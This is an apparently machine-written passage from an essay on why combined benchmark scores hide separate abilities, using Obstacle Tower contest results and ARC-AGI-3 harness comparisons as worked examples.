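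People presumably had no difficulty recognising a door in an Industrial tower. They may have been slower to notice hazards that looked unfamiliar, or the Industrial floors may have been harder to play. A theme changes shapes as well as colours, so it may also change how a player must approach a ledge or an obstacle. The strong test may therefore test more than vision, for both people and agents.

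Juliani and colleagues did not rotate the themes, so their results cannot show whether their agents scored poorly on Industrial towers because the theme is hard or because it was new to them. Training and testing an agent on Industrial towers would have shown how hard the theme is in itself. In *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, an agent trained on several themes at once learned Industrial faster than Ancient. This is some evidence that Juliani and colleagues' agents scored poorly because the theme was new rather than because it was hard.

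The agents may also have had less visual variety in training than the description of the experiment implies. The two training themes were Ancient and Moorish, but the standard game shows Moorish only from floor 10, and no agent in the study got that far. Unless the researchers changed the order for training, the agents practised only in Ancient and then had to play in another theme, with no chance to learn that the same door can come in different styles. Many of the volunteers, who finished about 12 floors in practice, would have seen both training themes.

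## What a combined score can reveal in principle

Several explanations fit the early agents stopping at floor 5, and better experiments could have ruled some of them out. But part of the ambiguity comes from how a combined score is calculated, and it would remain even if researchers tested every agent a million times, as a simple model of the tower shows.

### The same odds on every floor

Suppose an agent has the same chance, q, of passing every floor, whatever happened on the floors below. It finishes at least one floor with probability q, at least two with probability q², and so on. In a tower with no top, its average score is the sum of these probabilities:

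q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q)

An agent with q = 0.9 averages 9 floors, and one with q = 0.95 averages 19, so halving the failure rate about doubles the score. A ceiling shrinks the difference. In the first release, which had 25 floors, the same agents would average 8.4 and 13.7.

Let q = vision × control × planning, where each ability is a number between 0 and 1. A vision value of 0.9 means that on one floor in ten the agent misreads the scene badly enough to fail, even if it does everything else right. Multiplying assumes that failures of the three abilities are independent and that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. Psychologists call such abilities non-compensatory. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, also multiply vision by navigation when they model agents in a different 3D game, because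 navigation skill is useless to an agent that can't see.

This model has no separate factor for generalisation. Poor generalisation appears as lower values for vision, control and planning on unfamiliar towers, which is close to how Juliani and colleagues discuss it.

### Different weaknesses, same score

These three agents have very different problems:

| Agent | Vision | Control | Planning | q | Average floors |
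|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees badly | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Plans badly | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Slightly weak at everything | 0.9655 | 0.9655 | 0.9655 | 0.90 | 9 |

Running the three agents more often does not help distinguish them. The chance of finishing exactly n floors is qⁿ(1 − q), which depends only on q, so they have the same average, the same spread and the same chance of reaching floor 30.

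In an example from Burden and colleagues' game, a reward disappears behind one of three walls and the agent has to go and get it. The agent must understand that a hidden object still exists, remember which wall it is behind, and find its way there over some ramps. If the agent fails, nobody can tell from that one result which of these it could not do.

### What an improvement is worth

Suppose a researcher improves an agent's vision from 0.90 to 0.95. If its control and planning are perfect, its average rises from 9 floors to 19. If its control is perfect but its planning is only 0.5, q rises from 0.45 to 0.475, and the average rises from 0.82 floors to 0.90. The same improvement in vision adds 10 floors to one agent's average and about 0.09 to the other's.

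Most of this difference arises because the attempt ends at the first failed floor, rather than from the multiplication. Poor planning halves the gain in q, from 0.05 to 0.025. But even a full gain of 0.05, from 0.45 to 0.50, would add only 0.18 floors, because an agent that fails half the floors it attempts rarely gets high enough to benefit. The same effect occurs in any benchmark that ends the attempt at the first failure, even if it tests a single ability.

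Larger gains take fewer attempts to detect. With the strong planner, about 20 attempts with each version of the agent would typically be enough to put the difference at twice its standard error. With the weak planner, it would take about 1,700. A researcher who tested the new vision system with the weak planner for a few dozen attempts would probably conclude that vision hardly matters in this game, but that is true only while planning is this poor. Perfect planning would take the same agent from 0.8 floors to 9 with no change to its vision.

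The generalisation gap has the same problem. An agent that passes 90% of familiar floors and 80% of new ones averages 9 familiar floors and 4 new ones, a gap of 5. An agent that passes 95% and 90% averages 19 and 9, a gap of 10. The second agent's gap is twice as large, even though its pass rate drops by half as much on new floors.

### What a locked door hides

A gate is a point that an agent cannot pass without one particular skill. Suppose that no agent can open the locked doors on floor 5, so each can finish at most floors 0 to 4. An agent that passes each lower floor it reaches with probability q finishes q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵ floors on average. This is 3.7 floors when q is 90% and 4.9 when q is 99%. In an endless tower without the gate, the averages would be 9 and 99.

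An attempt that ends at the door shows that the agent could get at least that far, but not how it would cope with the block puzzles that begin at floor 10 or with the enemies further up. Statisticians call this censoring, because the observation stops before the event of interest, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive.

The order of the gates also affects the ranking. An agent that can open doors but not solve block puzzles can score 10, while an agent with the opposite skills can't score more than 5. If the designers had put the puzzles first, the ranking would reverse.

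The published results fit a tower with gates much better than one with constant odds. Under constant odds, an agent that averages 5 floors should have a standard deviation of about 5.5, because many attempts would end on the first floors and a few would go very high. In the conference version of the baseline study, the PPO agent averaged 5.0 floors on the single tower it was trained on and the Rainbow agent averaged 7.0, both with no spread. People's scores also varied less than constant odds would produce. With a ceiling of 25 floors, an average of 15 should come with a standard deviation of about 9, but the volunteers' was about 3. So people's risk of failing must have been low on the lower floors and higher further up.

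Scores clustered in the public contest too. Unity listed 44 participants who qualified for its second round, and 33 of them averaged between 5.0 and 5.6 floors. The list leaves out entrants who fell just short, because qualifying required an average of at least 5, but the qualifiers' scores were still heavily concentrated just above the first locked doors. Those 33 agents may have differed greatly in how well they would have handled higher floors.

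### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

The alternative to multiplying is adding, which suits abilities that are compensatory, so that plenty of one makes up for a shortage of another. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, compare the two in item response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates people's skills from their test answers. For two skills s₁ and s₂, simplified here to equal weights and average difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

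- compensatory: 1/(1 + e^−(s₁ + s₂))
- non-compensatory: 1/(1 + e^−s₁) × 1/(1 + e^−s₂)

A student with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −2 is strong in one skill and equally weak in the other. The additive formula gives this student a 50% chance of success, and the multiplicative formula gives about 10%. Tamano and colleagues' example of a multiplicative problem is the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which requires knowledge of both fractions and equations.

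In Obstacle Tower, some skills can make up for others and some cannot. An agent without the key cannot pass a locked door, however well it sees or jumps. But an agent that plans poor routes can still finish in time if it moves quickly and collects time orbs, and one that searches every room will usually find the key without planning. Other skills can therefore partly replace planning, so the purely multiplicative model is too strict about it.

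The data often can't settle which formula is right. According to earlier work that Tamano and colleagues review, the additive and multiplicative models fit data from multiplicative tests almost equally well, particularly when the skills tend to go together. When the additive model is used on a multiplicative test, the errors are concentrated among people with uneven skills, whose stronger skill it underestimates. Tamano and colleagues explain that the additive model predicts these people will succeed on problems they fail, so fitting it to their failures lowers the estimates of their skills. They also found that it slightly overestimates people near the average in both skills.

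The wrong formula would make an agent with excellent vision and poor planning look mediocre at vision, and this is exactly the kind of agent a researcher would hope to diagnose.

### What would tell the abilities apart

In statistics, a model's parameters are identifiable if different values always lead to different patterns of data. In the simple tower, vision, control and planning are not identifiable from the number of floors, because there is only one equation for three unknowns and many combinations produce the same q.

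More equations would solve this, and they could come from versions of the tower that each remove one demand. Take an agent with vision 0.95, control 0.90 and planning 0.80:

1. On ordinary floors it passes 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68.4% of the time.
2. On floors with a single obvious route and no keys or puzzles, it passes 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time. Dividing 68.4 by 85.5 gives its planning, 0.80.
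3. On floors with keys and puzzles but no pits, enemies or awkward jumps, it passes 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the time. Dividing 68.4 by 76 gives its control, 0.90.
4. Dividing 85.5% by 0.90 gives its vision, 0.95.

The method works without a task that uses vision alone, which helps because an agent in this game always needs to see, but it requires many attempts. With 25 attempts at each kind of floor, the standard error of the difference between 68.4% and 76% is larger than the difference itself. With about 400 at each, the difference would be roughly 2.4 standard errors.

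Results from ordinary play could also help if researchers published them for each floor and room. Floors 0 to 4 need hardly any planning, and floors 5 to 9 add keys and locked doors. If an agent's pass rate falls from 95% to 76% between the two groups, the new demands account for a factor of 0.8. Those demands involve vision as well as planning, because the agent must also recognise a small rotating key.

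Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, worked out exactly what a test needs under a simple multiplicative model. In their model, a person either has a skill or lacks it, and needs every skill a question requires, apart from occasional slips and lucky guesses. They proved that the test identifies everything in the model if and only if it meets these conditions:

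- For each skill, some question requires that skill and no other.
- At least three questions require each skill.
- Once one single-skill question per skill is set aside, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining questions.

Gu and Xu illustrate the last condition with a simulated test of ten questions, two that need one skill each and eight that need both. With 100,000 simulated test-takers, two different sets of estimates fitted the data equally well, and more test-takers would not have helped to distinguish them. In one set, the chance of guessing correctly was 20% for each of the first two questions, while in the other it was 32% for the first and 5% for the second.

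Agents' abilities come in degrees, so the theorem does not apply directly to Obstacle Tower. It is still a useful warning, because a benchmark in which nearly every task needs every ability at once resembles the eight joint questions. Adding one separate test for vision and one for planning might not be enough, and varying which abilities the joint tasks combine would be better. Burden and colleagues call this logic triangulation. If the agent that failed to fetch the hidden reward does well on other tasks that need memory, and on others that need navigation, the most likely remaining explanation is that it does not understand hidden objects.

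### Are the odds really constant?

Dividing one pass rate by another is valid only if removing one demand leaves the agent's other abilities unchanged. Evidence from language models suggests that removing a demand can change them.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model much like the simple tower model for AI agents that do office and programming work. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a person. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the model's fit to data on 170 tasks as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any failure means failing the whole task. Similarly, in the tower, an agent with q = 0.9 has a 35% chance of finishing at least ten floors and a 12%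 chance of finishing at least twenty.

By 2026 Ord had changed position and concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports this change and argues that the data can't establish a falling rate, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent climbs equal numbers of easy and hard towers, with a 95% chance of passing each floor in an easy tower and a 50% chance in a hard one. Among the attempts that reach each floor, its pass rate is 73% on floor 0, 79% on floor 1 and 85% on floor 2. The agent seems to improve as it climbs, but its chance of passing a floor is constant within each tower. The pass rate rises because more attempts fail early in the hard towers, so most of the survivors are in easy ones.

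According to Zhao, repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate these explanations if the attempts are independent. Juliani and colleagues recommended five attempts on each of five new towers, which would provide this kind of data, though five towers are very few. Most tests of language models record only whether the agent completed the whole task. Obstacle Tower has the advantage of recording the floor on which each attempt ended, and every attempt starts with the same kind of lower floors.

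Zhao also found direct evidence that the odds of getting a step right can depend on the length of the task. In four experiments with two language models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause much of the drop. An agent in Obstacle Tower has no prompt listing the floors to come, so that cause would not apply to it. But the result is a reason to check whether a floor without keys is easier only because it needs no planning, or also because it is shorter and has fewer places to fall.

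### Does the test measure what its labels claim?

Even if researchers could estimate the three factors perfectly, they would still have to establish construct validity by showing that "vision" and "planning" are the right names for them. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two kinds of evidence that psychologists still ask for. Convergent validity means that independent ways of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. As Campbell and Fiske point out, each test score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it, so a researcher needs at least two traits and two methods to tell them apart.

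In one of their examples, a study from the 1930s, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test was meant to measure the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected the children's general opinions of each other more than courtesy or honesty.

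For Obstacle Tower, convergent validity would require a second way to measure each ability. Vision, for example, could be measured in the tower by changing the theme and lighting while keeping the floors the same, and outside it by a different game in which the agent only has to walk to a door in a cluttered room. Agents that do well on one vision test should tend to do well on the other. Discriminant validity would require scores on the two vision tests to correlate more strongly with each other than the tower's vision scores do with its planning scores. With three abilities and two methods, each agent would have six scores, and the comparison would need dozens of agents. Juliani and colleagues had one kind of score for four trained agents.

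Measuring each ability by floors finished would probably fail the discriminant test. Suppose a researcher builds one set of towers with confusing textures to test vision and another with many keys to test planning. The number of floors finished on either set depends on vision, control and planning, so the two scores would rise and fall together even if the abilities were unrelated. Dividing pass rates, as in the four-step example, partly avoids this problem.

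Differences in the amount of training could also make separate abilities look like one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the "capabilities" that standard statistical methods extract from many language-model benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. In the tower, an agent with ten times as much practice will probably see, move and plan better, so a statistical analysis of many agents might find one ability where there are three.

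Benchmarks often neglect these questions. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 61% of the benchmarks defined what they measured as a combination of several abilities, as Obstacle Tower does. Only 53% offered evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component separately and testing side skills on their own. For a set of school mathematics problems that need both reading comprehension and reasoning, they suggest labelling how much of each skill every problem requires. The equivalent for Obstacle Tower would be labelling how difficult the vision, control and planning are in every room.

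In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that no fixed set of data can measure a general ability such as "language understanding". One of their examples was GLUE, a popular collection of English tests that mixes knowledge of the language with knowledge of the world. They also objected that benchmark designers choose tasks for convenience instead of deriving them from a theory of the ability.

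Raji and colleagues mostly do not discuss games, and Obstacle Tower is less vulnerable than GLUE in one way, because its generator can keep producing new floors. But the objection about theory still applies to it. Juliani and colleagues took the floor-layout method from research on designing adventure games, and the room templates from a system like the one in the video game Spelunky. These are good ways to make a game, but they are not evidence that a locked door measures planning.

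### When one number is enough

A combined score can still be useful to someone who wants to know whether an agent will succeed at a task that requires seeing, moving and planning together, and who may not care how good it is at each. If two agents both have q = 0.9 and the new task makes the same demands in the same proportions, both will pass 90% of its stages, whatever their separate weaknesses. The combined score also captures things that separate tests miss, such as whether an agent chooses routes that suit its own jumping. Raji and colleagues would have less to object to here, since they recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and "climb as far as possible in an unfamiliar tower" is one.

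The reply holds only if the new task is similar. The agent with vision 0.9 and the agent with planning 0.9, each perfect at everything else, would score differently on a game whose levels each contain two planning problems instead of one. The agent with poor vision would still pass 90% of levels and average 9, while the poor planner would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and average 4.3. Their tower scores were equal and so could not have predicted the difference. Burden and colleagues likewise consider the total scores of large collections of tests of little value for predicting how a system will do on a specific new task.

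How similar the tasks must be depends on their mix of demands, which a benchmark with a single score does not report. A warehouse robot may need to see as well as the agent in the tower but plan far less, so a buyer would need to know whether the agent's failures came from poor vision. A developer deciding what to improve next also needs to know where the failures came from. For the weak planner in the earlier example, the wrong choice would have taken 1,700 attempts to gain a tenth of a floor.

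## What contest entries and leaderboards show

Unity's public Obstacle Tower Challenge in 2019 produced far more results than Juliani and colleagues' four agents. The entrants chose their own methods, computers and training times, so the contest is observational evidence, like a comparison of patients who picked their own treatments. If one entry finished more floors than another, something about it was probably better, but the ranking alone can't show what.

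Round one ran from 11 February to 30 April on the 25-floor version of the game. According to Unity, it drew more than 2,000 entries from over 350 teams. Teams that averaged at least five floors could enter round two, which ran from 15 May to 15 July on the 100-floor version 2.0. The contest received almost 3,000 submissions in total. Entrants practised on 100 towers, and the organisers tested their agents on five hidden towers that followed the same rules. They left out the harder test with an unfamiliar visual theme, which Unity's own agents had failed.

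Booth explains that the contest's website showed entrants how their agent had done on each of the five hidden towers, and that they could then change the agent and submit it again. Over several submissions, Booth's agent passed floor 10 on each hidden tower at least once, but never on all five in the same run. With hundreds of teams making adjustments like this, some scores probably benefited from luck or from tuning to those five towers.

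### The top six

Unity published the final scores with a short description of each entry:

| Entrant | Average floors | Use of recorded human play | Other main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Nichol | 19.4 | Agent first learned to imitate it | Object classifier, record of the last 50 steps |
| Compscience.org | 16.0 | None listed | Fewer actions, reshaped reward, 10 billion steps of training |
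| Songbin Choi | 13.2 | Mixed into training | Action sequences for subtasks, memory, mirrored images |
| Joe Booth | 10.8 | Floor 10 only, mixed into training | Fewer actions, reshaped reward, memory |
| Doug Meng | 10.0 | None listed | A different algorithm (IMPALA), four stacked images |
| UEFDL | 10.0 | Tried in side experiments | One network for floors 0 to 4, another for floors 5 to 9 |

All six averages are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each agent had one attempt at each of the five towers. In that case, Nichol's agent finished 97 floors in five attempts. If attempts varied by about three floors either way, as the human volunteers' did in the baseline study, the standard error of each average would be 3/√5, or about 1.3 floors. Nichol's lead over Compscience.org would then be about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, and Choi's lead over Booth about 1.3 times. Nichol's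 lead over Booth would be 4.5 times the standard error, which is very unlikely to be luck.

The agents' performance may have varied more than people's. The team that came seventh, which later wrote *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, found that its agent could finish every floor available to it on one attempt and get stuck on the first floor on another, even in the same tower.

Three of the top six entries scored between 10.0 and 10.8, just past the point where the block puzzles begin. UEFDL, a team from the University of Eastern Finland, scored 10, the most its entry could have scored because it had no network that could solve the block puzzle. Meng got the same score with a single network for all floors, whereas UEFDL's entry needed a person to decide that it should switch networks at floor 5.

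### How the winning agent worked

Nichol trained the agent in three stages:

1. Nichol trained a classifier, a network that learns from labelled examples, to recognise objects such as boxes and doors.
2. A second network learned to imitate recordings of people playing. This method is called behavioural cloning.
3. The imitating network then practised in the tower with a modified version of PPO, using the game's own rewards.

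According to *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, the agent received both the current image and a record of the last 50 steps during play. For each step, the record included the classifier's output, the action, the reward and whether the agent held a key. The agent could therefore use information about a door it had passed a few seconds earlier without having to learn what to remember.

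The modification to PPO is the cleverest part. PPO normally gives a small bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), the entropy is −Σ p(a) ln p(a), and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus stops the agent from settling too early on one way of playing. Nichol replaced it with a penalty for straying from the imitating network:

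Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/h(a))

Here h(a) is the probability that the imitating network would take the same action in the same situation. The penalty, called the KL divergence, is zero when the agent plays exactly like the imitator. If h(a) were 1/54 for each of the game's 54 actions, the penalty would equal ln 54 minus the entropy, and minimising it would be the same as maximising the entropy. Nichol's penalty therefore pushes the agent towards playing like a person instead of pressing buttons at random, as the usual bonus does. An agent that experiments near human play will often push a box roughly where it needs to go, which almost never happens with random actions.

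Nichol also tried feeding the agent the classifier's internal features instead of its final outputs, but this worked less well. This suggests the agent benefited more from a short list of named objects than from a richer description it had to interpret itself.

### What produced the 19.4 floors?

Several abilities could account for the winning score, and people supplied part of each. The agent used vision, since its classifier worked from the image, but a person had chosen which objects it should look for. The agent also solved block puzzles in towers it had never practised on, so it did more than replay recordings. But it learned to push the box onto the target by imitating people, and it is unclear whether it could have found that plan alone.

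People also did part of the work of control. Several entrants shortened the list of actions available to the agent. Booth tested lists of different lengths, with one training run of 10 million steps for each. Agents with 8, 20 or 27 actions reached about five floors, while those with 6 or all 54 reached about three. A person had first played with each list to check that it was enough to get to floor 10, so someone had already worked out which movements the game requires and the agent only had to learn when to use them.

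Comparing the entries doesn't show how much each ingredient contributed. Nichol, Choi and Booth all used recorded play and finished 19.4, 13.2 and 10.8 floors, so recordings alone did not determine the result. Nichol used the classifier and Choi did not, but their agents also differed in memory, training images and how they used the recordings. Even if each ingredient added a fixed number of floors, six scores could not determine the separate effects of more than six ingredients. Compscience.org, the runner-up, told Unity that it had not had time to work out how much each of its methods had helped.

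The clearest pattern is in how entries got past the block puzzle. *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* reports that the top four entries got past floor 10 by adding human demonstrations to PPO. Unity's description of the runner-up does not mention demonstrations, but it says the team used a penalty like Nichol's on the first floors to teach the agent particular behaviours.

Booth's agent learned to solve the block puzzle some of the time after Booth added recordings of people solving it to the training. When Booth removed the recordings, the agent slowly forgot how. The agent also finished higher floors, for which it had no recordings, so the demonstrations helped it past the puzzle without having to teach it everything that came after. Booth thought that Nichol's agent had been stuck at a similar level before Nichol added the penalty, and wanted to test whether the penalty alone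 would be enough to solve the puzzle.

### Training budgets and a slow simulator

The teams also gave their agents very different amounts of practice. Juliani and colleagues trained for 20 million steps, Booth's round-one agent had 200 million, and Compscience.org's had 10 billion. The length of a step varied between teams, but not nearly enough to explain a 500-fold difference. Compscience.org also concentrated practice on the floors and towers where its agent did neither well nor badly, so each step may have taught it more.

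Obstacle Tower is slow to run, which makes practice expensive. The team behind *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* measured the speed of several environments on one computer:

| Environment | Steps per second |
|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5,375 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 4,041 |
| MiniGrid FourRoom, a simple grid maze | 634 |
| Obstacle Tower, 10 floors | 51 |
| Obstacle Tower, 100 floors | 43 |

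At these speeds, 10 million steps take 31 minutes in CoinRun and 2.7 days in the tower. Ten billion steps in a single copy of the tower would take more than seven years, so Compscience.org must have run many copies at once.

The slowness also helps explain why so few entrants isolated what worked. Booth tried to do this between the two rounds with 17 experiments, adding changes one at a time or in combination. Each experiment had three training runs of 10 million steps, and together they took more than 250 hours. Only the shorter list of actions made a clear difference. Booth also tested fewer stacked images, recurrent memory, the time and key count supplied as separate numbers, and training settings borrowed from an experiment in a similar 3D maze.

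Either those changes were useless or 10 million steps were too few to show their value. Booth suspected the runs were too short and estimated that each might need 150 to 200 million steps, or 75 to 100 hours. Repeating all 51 runs at that length would take five to seven months on one computer, but round two lasted only two months.

A team's budget and engineering skill affect its score along with its agent's abilities. The contestant from Two Six Technologies put the cost of renting a suitable computer at up to $30 a day, and later found that the test never began if an agent took more than about five seconds to load. The contestant's agent could already reach floor 5 reliably, but it would have had no score without a fix for the loading time.

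### The comparison with people

Unity wrote that Nichol's agent performed about as well as experienced human players, and that people with no video game experience finish 15 floors on average. That average comes from the baseline study, in which volunteers played version 1.0, but the contest's final round used version 2.0.

The version change could have raised or lowered people's scores. Unity made the block puzzle more forgiving and stopped characters from falling through the floor, but it also made the higher floors more dangerous. Without a new test of people on version 2.0, nobody can say whether their average would still be 15.

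The claim that Nichol's winning agent matched experienced players has little support. Choi, who became an expert at the game while recording demonstrations, estimated human performance at around floor 30, ten floors above the agent, though this is the estimate of one very practised player. It is reasonable to say that the agent beat the beginners' average on an older version of the game.

### A later score of 23.6

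The highest published score for the tower seems to be in *Unity 3D Obstacle Tower Environment*, a documentation page for the software library PyTorchRL. Its agent averaged 23.6 floors on five unseen towers after training on the usual 100 for about 11 days, on two machines with three graphics cards each. The training target was 600 million steps, a small fraction of Compscience.org's 10 billion, so the runner-up's score was not simply the result of more training than anyone else could manage.

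The recipe uses no recordings of people and rewards the agent for each stage of the block puzzle: 0.002 for detecting a box, 0.001 for finding where it belongs, and 1.5 for putting it there. Picking up a key earns an extra 1 point. The agent starts each attempt on a random floor, up to the highest it reached in the previous attempt, so it can practise difficult floors without climbing to them first. It has six actions and a network with memory. An agent can therefore get past floor 10 without demonstrations, although a person still had to break the puzzle into steps and assign a reward to each.

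The figure is somewhat flattering because PyTorchRL ran the agent on the set of test towers five times and reported the highest of the five averages. If an average over five towers varies by about 1.3 floors between attempts, the best of five will typically be about 1.5 floors above the agent's true average, which would then be around 22. PyTorchRL also reports that the agent was consistently above 19.4, so the improvement over Nichol is probably real. The 4.2-floor margin is less certain, particularly because the test towers may not have been the contest's hidden ones.

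### The same problem in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the software around a model can affect a combined score. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules for themselves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes the agent's input as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each with one of 16 colour numbers, and a list of legal actions.

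ARC-AGI-3 makes much lighter demands on vision and control than Obstacle Tower does, because the agent does not have to interpret a rendered scene or time its movements. It is still a combined benchmark, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that it tests: exploration, modelling how the game works, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a plan. The result is a single percentage, and an agent gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than a typical person. To set this standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

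ARC Prize's *Results* records a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the scores differ because the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

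The choice of harness changes the order of the models as well as their scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead and all three are within three points of each other.

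The harness also affects how much reasoning effort seems to matter. ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of this setting, which controls how long the model thinks. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it was between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. The adapter results alone would make extra thinking look almost worthless in these games, because scores near 100% leave little room for improvement. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

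OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense old conversation. In one game, no leading model had got beyond the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

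ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to write good notes or work everything out again, so the standard score partly measures note-taking. But if every company used its own harness, a difference in scores could come from the models or from the software around them. Since GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize has reported both scores and labelled them.

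Comparing scores across harnesses can still mislead readers. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July with the standard harness, and GPT-6 scored 99.9% in September with the adapter. With the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over GPT-5.6. The 37-point difference between GPT-6's two scores came from the change of harness.

Other harnesses do more of the agent's work. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model turn the grid into objects and variables, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan inside it. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 95.4%. Part of this rise comes from the scoring method, as with PyTorchRL's best of five. Schema first ran Sol at lower effort, then used maximum effort to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. That can't account for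 a rise of 82 points, but it means 95.4% is not the average result of a single run.

Comparing harnesses gives better evidence than comparing contest entries because the model and the games stay the same. But the adapter both preserves reasoning and condenses conversations, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

ARC Prize also runs a contest for ARC-AGI-3. Entrants work without internet access and within fixed limits on hardware and time, which removes some of the differences in computing power that complicated the Obstacle Tower results, at least during the test. But entrants still combine many methods. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours. The agent tested theories about each game in short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected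 theories and reusable scripts in files. Frieder also compressed the underlying language model to fit the hardware and trained it further for one of the final submissions. Frieder concluded that the result came from many choices working together, "not from any single component".

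## Experiments that change one feature of the task

The contest could not show why one agent beat another, because the entries differed in too many ways. An experimenter can instead train an agent on one version of the game, change one feature, and test the same agent again without further training. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, the change caused the fall. Sticky actions exposed memorised play in Atari games in this way.

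The altered version may simply be harder, in which case even an excellent player would lose points. Experimenters can check this by having people play both versions, or by training a new agent on the altered version to see what score is possible. In the baseline study of Obstacle Tower, people's scores also fell in the new theme, which made the agents' drop hard to interpret.

### New themes in the tower

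*Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* describes a better test of the themes. The baseline agents had probably seen only one theme in training, whereas this agent trained on 100 towers that switched at random between Ancient, Industrial and Modern. The researchers kept Moorish and Future for testing. They ended every tower after ten floors, so the highest possible score was 10 and the agent never reached the block puzzle. They ran the training three times and tested on five new towers, with three attempts at each tower in each theme.

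| Towers | Themes | Average floor reached |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Seen in training | 8.66 |
| New | Seen in training | About 6 |
| New | Never seen | 1.15 in one, 0.93 in the other |

The agent climbed about 2.7 fewer floors when the floor plans and rooms were new, and another five fewer when the theme was new too. The first figure may be too low, because the agent's score of 8.66 on familiar towers was close to the limit of 10, and it might have climbed further without that limit.

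In the themes the agent knew, most attempts ended on floor 5, where the locked doors begin. In the new themes, an average of about 1 means it usually failed on the lowest floors, which have no keys or puzzles. Poor planning can't explain these failures, because the agent only had to find a door and get through it, as it had done many thousands of times in other colours.

The failure could still have come from either vision or control. As in the baseline study, nobody trained agents on the held-out themes to check whether those themes are harder to play. There are ten ways to hold out two of the five themes, so trying them all would have taken ten times as much computing on a very slow game.

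A programming error may also have affected the agent's vision. Image colour values run from 0 to 255, and programmers usually divide them by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers report that their program accidentally did this twice, which left every value between 0 and about 0.004. The agent still learned well, but nobody knows whether it would have handled new themes better with correctly scaled input.

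### A jump that depends on the colour of the room

Appearance mattered even among the themes the agent had trained on. The clearest case is the double-jump key puzzle, which the agent solved in 30% to 33% of attempts in the Industrial and Modern themes but never in Ancient. It had 150 attempts in each theme, on towers it had not seen before, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

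If the researchers had tested the agent only in the Modern theme, they would have concluded that it could make difficult jumps about a third of the time, but from Ancient alone they would have concluded that it could not make them at all. Both results look like measurements of control, but they came from the same trained network. Each theme has its own version of the room, and the researchers do not say whether the gaps are equally wide, so some of the difference in results may come from differences between the rooms.

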